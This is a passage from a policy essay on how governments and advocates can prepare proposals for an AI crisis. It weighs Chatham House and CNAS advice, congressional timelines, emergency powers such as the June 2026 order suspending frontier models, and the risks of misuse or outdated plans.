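A proposal that needs a vote has a fourth step, passage by Congress. Congress passed the bank rescue 15 days after Paulson asked for it. Egan and colleagues report that the CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law of March 2020, took slightly over a week from the start of negotiations to the President's signature. If it takes seven days to find a draft bill, clear it and put it before congressional leaders, a bill moving at the pace of the CARES Act (taken as eight days) would pass on day 15, within the three-week window. At the pace of the bank rescue, it would pass on day 22, one day late.

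The test has three weaknesses. First, decision-makers can shorten legal clearance by accepting the risk of losing in court, as the Commerce Department seems to have done. Second, they can reopen a decision. A proposal that would have taken ten days missed the order of 12 June but could still have influenced the settlement of 30 June, so work on a proposal should continue after the first announcement. Third, a measure can pass the test even if nobody can carry it out in time, as with the plans to invade Cuba, which easily reached Kennedy's advisers.

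### The advice on offer

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, a London policy institute, give the fullest advice on preparing for an AI crisis. Their main finding, based on interviews and three deliberately different cases, is that crises speed up existing mechanisms and rarely create new ones.

In the 2007–08 financial crisis, central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies gained influence, and the Financial Stability Board grew out of an earlier forum. The crisis hurt all the major economies at once, and officials broadly understood how the damage spread. COVID-19 was also urgent, but the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers, and governments argued about the virus's origin and responded separately.

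The third case is WannaCry, a malicious program that locked files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and badly disrupted British hospitals. The UK's new National Cyber Security Centre could coordinate the response because people trusted its technical knowledge. Microsoft had released a free fix two months before the attack, but many organisations, including parts of the National Health Service, had not installed it.

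Three cases are a small base for a general finding, and much depends on what counts as an existing mechanism. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could count for or against the finding. But Wilkinson and colleagues published in March 2026, so they could not have fitted their argument to the June order. The order matches their argument fairly well in that officials used an old power. It matches less well on legitimacy. They expect a response to fragment or stall when people dispute the authority behind it, but Anthropic obeyed the order within hours even though many lawyers doubted its legal basis. Criminal penalties can make up for a lack of legitimacy, at least for a few weeks and within one country.

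Chatham House also wants governments to write emergency powers with defined triggers. Once a trigger is met, officials could demand data quickly and restrict an AI system for a limited time, subject to the courts and transparency rules. Chatham House would give government AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis and place their staff close to political leaders. It isn't clear that CAISI, the American institute, played any part before the June letter went out.

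Writing for CNAS, Egan and colleagues recommend a standing group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House's science office and the National Security Council. The group would keep "policy playbooks" that list the powers and other tools available for each kind of risk, and who must be told. These would be separate from the technical manuals for containing an incident.

The case for playbooks rests on speed. Egan and colleagues estimate that an ordinary federal rule takes two to three years to go from proposal to final form. The White House took 180 days to produce the AI Action Plan that the President ordered in January 2025, and in that time the length of software tasks AI could complete nearly tripled. Agencies can skip the usual public comment period for "good cause", but critics say they overuse the exception. None of this proves that playbooks improve decisions. RAND's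 idea of giving a playbook to only some groups of players would be an inexpensive way to test whether they do.

There is less advice for people outside government. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm suggests, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that advocates worried about AI would have more influence in a crisis if they prepared and positioned themselves beforehand. Positioning might mean years of contact with congressional staff, a reputation with committee chairs, proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation, and clear accounts of the problem that officials have already seen. Nearly all of this shortens the last step in the time test.

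The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. One of gabsherm's examples is the 2008 rescue. Officials wrote the three-page proposal for it in September, although the post says the Treasury drafted it months before the crash. They already had the April memo's list of options, so the example supports having agreed options ready more than having legal text ready. Another example is the Patriot Act, which took up surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support before the attacks of September 2001. As the post acknowledges, people inside government carried the measures in all its examples, so the examples do not show that outsiders can do the same.

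The post's third example, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, shows how preparation works when Congress decides. The commission, an official body on cyber defence, published more than 80 recommendations in 2020. Nine months later the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders got into government and company networks through a software supplier. In 2022 Congress drew heavily on the commission's list when it passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. According to gabsherm, the government carried out roughly 80 per cent of the recommendations over five years.

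That is a far better record than any proposal had in the fast cases, in large part because Congress had more than a year after the hack to turn a recommendation into a statute. The commission could therefore offer a long list and let legislators choose, whereas a group with one day could not have read the list. So the Solarium's success is little help in deciding what to give officials before an emergency, though it is encouraging for the bills that the new Congress may take up in 2027.

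### Who gains from advance placement

If decision-makers get proposals from people they already know, those with access to them gain the most. In the table, the people who carried proposals were officials, executives and employees, and Jassy ran a company that was a major investor in the lab he was reporting on. By gabsherm's count, industry has more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists, while several public bodies that once linked safety specialists to government have closed or lost part of their role.

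Better preparation by outsiders would narrow this gap but not close it. They may have a better chance of influencing the legislation that sets officials' powers, because it is written more slowly. The FRONTIER Act's rules on who may stop a model, for how long and with what appeal would limit officials making quick decisions. Anyone can read the bill and lobby to change it, whereas only people who were invited could do that with the White House's review framework.

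Powers that are ready to use are also open to misuse. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the June order amounted to the compulsory approval system that the President's own executive order had disclaimed, and that it was imposed on a company the administration already disliked. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. This does not prove a political motive, but one is hard to rule out when a standing power has no published criteria.

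Having no proposals ready would not prevent misuse either. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect that if civilian agencies have no tested way to respond, intelligence and military officials, who prefer secrecy and central control, will respond instead. They worry most about open models, where, without an agreed evaluation method, officials could easily persuade a president that a ban was the only choice. In *Locked Down*, Leicht proposes dividing security powers between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and Congress, and between government and outside bodies.

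Each extra signature on an order takes time, so the FRONTIER Act lets one Secretary act at once but makes the order lapse after 45 days. A prepared order could likewise include an expiry date and the conditions for lifting it. However, a carefully drafted power is harder to challenge in court, which is a reason to debate its limits before anyone needs it.

### Plans that age and leaders who don't believe them

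The US government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not substantially revise it for eight years, although the threats had changed greatly. Officials released a draft update in late 2024, and Egan and colleagues found that it was still not final on 1 November 2025. If technology changed ten times faster than usual, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed decade, an eight-year gap would span 80 years of ordinary progress. Even with a revision every six months, there would be five years of ordinary progress between revisions.

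An outdated plan can be worse than none if people trust it. Leicht gives the example of the Maginot Line in *Against Wake-Up Calls*. France built it along its German border to stop an infantry assault like those of the First World War, and in 1940 German motorised forces went round it through the Ardennes. The parts of an AI plan that depend on a model's abilities or an amount of computing power will become outdated fastest. A list of who may give an order, whom they must consult and how a company can appeal should last longer, and checking it twice a year takes little work.

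Prepared proposals may matter little compared with what leaders believe. In RAND's exercise about a Chinese crash programme, players chose differently because they held different beliefs about the technology. From April 2008, Paulson had the option of buying bank shares, but he resisted it until events in the markets changed his mind. If so, an advocate who gets one hour with a future decision-maker should spend it explaining the danger rather than the remedy.

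That is probably right about whether leaders act, but less convincing about what they do. In June 2026, the officials did not doubt that Mythos-class models were dangerous, yet they used a provision about particular countries to switch off two models worldwide. Paulson's change of mind led to a programme within days partly because his staff already had the idea. An alarmed leader with no specific measure ready will fall back on the first rule of thumb that comes to mind, as Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect.

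### Waiting for a crisis

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht mainly objects to the assumption that a useful crisis will come. Safeguards may stop the smaller accidents that would have alerted people, so that the first visible harm is very large. Near misses rarely make national news. Job losses might build up too gradually to make headlines in any single month.

People might also fail to recognise AI's role in a disaster. A cyberattack planned with AI may look like the work of an unusually skilled gang until investigators finish, months after legislators have tightened rules for power companies and moved on. Leicht therefore wants policy organisations to invest in identifying AI's role in a harm before the window closes. That would be useful preparation, and it doesn't require guessing which crisis will come.

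Even a crisis that everybody blames on AI may lead politicians to consult people other than specialists in dangerous models, and to adopt different remedies. If the shock is unemployment, they will call unions and employers. If it is a faked video, they may write rules for social media. Leicht suspects that the first shock will matter most, because positions will have hardened and laws will have passed by the time the second arrives. Leicht suggests building alliances now with groups that such an event could make important.

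Wilkinson and colleagues accept much of this. They call their approach "explicitly second-best" and would prefer governments and companies to agree before anything goes wrong. They disagree with Leicht mostly about whether that is realistic. They think binding international agreement is close to impossible without a shock, whereas Leicht thinks today's chance may be the best some proposals get.

Both could be right about different measures. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that software companies could use a few weeks of early access to Mythos to repair their programs, but nobody can develop vaccines, stockpile protective equipment or set up disease surveillance in that time. Officials cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, or easily retrieve exported chips. Advocates of biological defenses, or of limits on open models and chip exports, therefore have little reason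 to wait for an emergency. An order to suspend a model for 45 days has no use until there is a model to suspend, so advocates can keep a draft ready while they argue for the other measures.
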